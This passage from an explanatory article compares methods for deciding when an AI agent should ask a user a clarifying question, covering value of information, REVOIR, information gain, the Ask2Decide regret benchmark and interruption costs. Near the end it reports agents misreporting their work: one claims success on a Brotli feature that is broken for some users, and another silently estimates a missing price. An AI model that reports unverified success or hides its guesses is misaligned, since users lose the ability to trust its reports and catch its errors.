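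value of asking = expected result after the answer − cost of the question and answer

value of acting = expected result of the best action now

It asks only if the value of asking is higher.

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 70% chance that the developer wants the quick tests. The right choice is worth 100 points and the wrong one 20. If the agent runs the quick tests now, it can expect 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 76 points. If it asks first, it can expect 100 points, minus a penalty for interrupting the developer. The answer is therefore worth 24 points, and the agent should ask if the penalty is smaller than that. If the agent were 95% sure, the answer would be worth only 4 points.

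REVOIR estimates these quantities with a language model. For an ambiguous question, the model lists five things the user might mean and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. It then drafts several clarifying questions, simulates the user's reply under each meaning, and scores the response it would give afterward. The user sets a limit on how many words they are willing to read and write per message, and REVOIR penalizes only messages over that limit.

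A common alternative is to ask the question with the highest information gain, meaning the one that reduces uncertainty the most. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* trains agents to ask questions that reduce uncertainty about the user's goal. But some uncertainty doesn't matter. For an agent fixing a rounding bug, the developer's preferred browser is irrelevant. Yet if the agent has no idea which of six browsers the developer prefers, asking would remove about 2.6 bits of uncertainty (one bit is the uncertainty of a coin toss), while asking which tests to run would remove only 0.9.

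Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on ambiguous factual questions, scoring the answers from 0 to 1. With a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, REVOIR's best score was 0.553, after an average of 5.6 questions. A version based on information gain peaked at 0.540 and did not improve as it asked more questions, up to nine. Answering immediately scored 0.495. These differences are modest, and a standard agent that made none of these calculations scored 0.541 after 3.8 questions, about the same as REVOIR after a similar number of questions.

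The results were better in a simulated kitchen, where the agent had to cook for users with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 49.5% of new users' preferences, about as many as an agent that always asked, while asking one eleventh as many questions. When it also had examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56.0%. An agent trained for the task satisfied about 44% and asked around five times as many questions.

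REVOIR also allows for users who correct a mistake without being asked. In the test with factual questions, when users could make corrections, it needed 3.6 questions and corrections per conversation and scored 0.57. The version based on information gain needed 6.9 and scored almost the same, 0.58. Acting first makes sense for a draft the user will read anyway, but not for an order the shop won't take back.

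All of this work used simulated users. REVOIR also considers only one question at a time, so it can miss a question that becomes important only after another is answered. Suri, Mathur and colleagues describe a further problem in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*. An agent can be uncertain about what the user wants or about its own predictions, and asking the user helps mainly with the first.

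### Ask2Decide

An agent's estimate of a question's value is hard to check because the true value is usually unknown. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with Ask2Decide, a benchmark of 43 planning tasks such as routing vehicles and scheduling nurses. An optimization program calculates the best plan with and without each missing fact. The agent has to get the facts from an operator, who is either a person or a simulated user.

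A plan's loss is 0 if it is the best possible and 1 if nobody can carry it out. Otherwise, it is the share by which the plan falls short of the best one, up to 1. The cost of not knowing a fact, called its regret, is

regret = the smallest, over all plans, of max(loss if the fact is false, loss if the fact is true)

Suppose a delivery driver can take a direct route of 100 kilometers or a detour of 120, and the direct road may be closed. The direct route has a loss of 0 if the road is open and 1 if it is closed. The detour has a loss of 0.2 if the road is open and 0 if it is closed. The detour is the safest choice, and its worst loss, 0.2, is the regret. If the detour were as short as the direct route, the regret would be 0, and the agent wouldn't need to ask about the road.

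Unlike value of information, regret doesn't require an estimate of how likely the fact is. The drawback is that a one-in-a-million road closure counts as much as a likely one.

A fact can sound important and still have no regret. In a task about blending candy, today's price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but doesn't change the best blend. Knowing the price wouldn't have saved any money, so its regret is 0. The price of maltose does change the best blend, and its regret is 0.093.

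Regret also depends on what else the agent knows. In a task with two vehicles that carry passengers, a 25-minute limit on each ride has no effect by itself, but once the agent knows the other missing facts, not knowing the limit leaves a regret of 0.141. An agent that considers one question at a time could easily skip asking about the limit.

To see whether agents can tell which facts matter, Tang and colleagues included "twins", which resemble the useful facts but don't affect the best plan. For example, vehicle 1 has to return by 10:00, which changes the plan, and vehicle 2 has to return by 10:40, which doesn't. The table shows each model's average loss on its first plan:

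| Model | Questions per task | Loss when told everything | Loss when it had to ask | Useful facts learned | Twins learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 0.26 | 0.82 | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 0.17 | 0.98 | 3% | 0% |

The models could plan well when they had the facts, but they learned useful facts only slightly more often than useless ones. On 17 of the larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions on average and learned 37% of the useful facts and 39% of their useless twins. Asking more questions doesn't help much if the agent chooses them almost at random.

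The rules make the tasks harder than some real conversations because the operator answers only questions about a specific object. "Any other constraints?" gets no useful reply, though a real dispatcher might well mention the driver who has to be back by 10:00. The agents also had no optimization program that knew the missing facts, but an agent can roughly apply the same test before asking by making a plan for each likely answer and checking whether the plans differ.

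### When the estimates are wrong

Agents have to estimate p, e, g and L, and their estimates won't be precise. In the example with the two-hour loss, the best choice changes from searching to asking when the chance of a wrong answer passes 3.7%, but no agent can reliably tell 3% from 5%.

Small errors near the threshold waste little time. At 5%, an agent that wrongly searches first loses 56 seconds on average. Overconfidence wastes more. If the agent believes that 1% of the answers it finds are wrong and the true figure is 10%, it expects searching first to take about 3 minutes. The real average is about 9.5 minutes, nearly twice as long as asking. An agent would make better estimates from records of its past searches, including which answers later proved wrong, than from its own sense of confidence.

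No formula helps with a question the agent hasn't thought of. In HiL-Bench, agents had to explore the database before they could see most of the gaps.

Estimates of how readily users will correct a mistake may be wrong too. Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions. After a wrong plan, 43% of the people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated user. The participants weren't experts and worked from notes the researchers gave them, so real dispatchers may be more forthcoming. Still, an agent that acts first and relies on corrections may learn only that something is wrong.

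### The cost of interruptions

Answer times also vary. A developer who is watching the agent might answer in ten seconds, which reduces p × a in the README example from 180 seconds to 6, less than the 20 seconds needed to search. Searching the README for the test command is still almost always the better choice, because a second of an agent's time usually costs the user much less than a second of their own attention. To account for this difference, s and a need a common unit, such as money.

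Much of the time a question takes from the developer goes to the interruption. If the developer needs 4 minutes to switch tasks and return, and 1 minute to answer each question, six questions take 30 minutes when asked separately and 10 minutes when asked together. If an agent has to interrupt anyway, adding another question takes only 1 more minute of the developer's time, so the agent should search less before asking it.

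Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, observed 12 employees of a large technology company using an agent that operates a web browser. Six of them liked its clarifying questions and wanted more, and two of these six wanted the questions grouped into one interruption. The group was small, already knew about agents, and used this one for only an hour. People who use an agent all day may feel differently.

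If each needless question takes 5 minutes, an agent could ask 24 of them to prevent one two-hour loss and still break even. But few users would put up with 24 interruptions, and some would start to answer without reading carefully. Each additional question therefore probably does more harm than the last, so an agent should consider how many it has already asked before asking another.

### Reporting choices afterward

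An agent can avoid some interruptions by making a choice and reporting it. Fang and colleagues built a Claude Code plugin that reports such choices after the work is finished. In one demonstration, the agent added support for Brotli, a compression format, to a Python library and reported success. The plugin's report showed that Brotli needed a newer version of another library than the project required, so the feature wouldn't work for some users. Writing the code took 40 seconds and cost $0.47, and the report took another 90 seconds and cost $0.17.

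Such reports help only if the user reads them and notices the mistake. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked participants to find out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. In six of the twelve attempts, the agent couldn't find the children's price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of those three got the right answer. In a later study with 12 participants, an interface that listed the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster, but it didn't make their judgments meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. A report can therefore reasonably replace a question only when a mistake is easy to fix, as with the login page's address.
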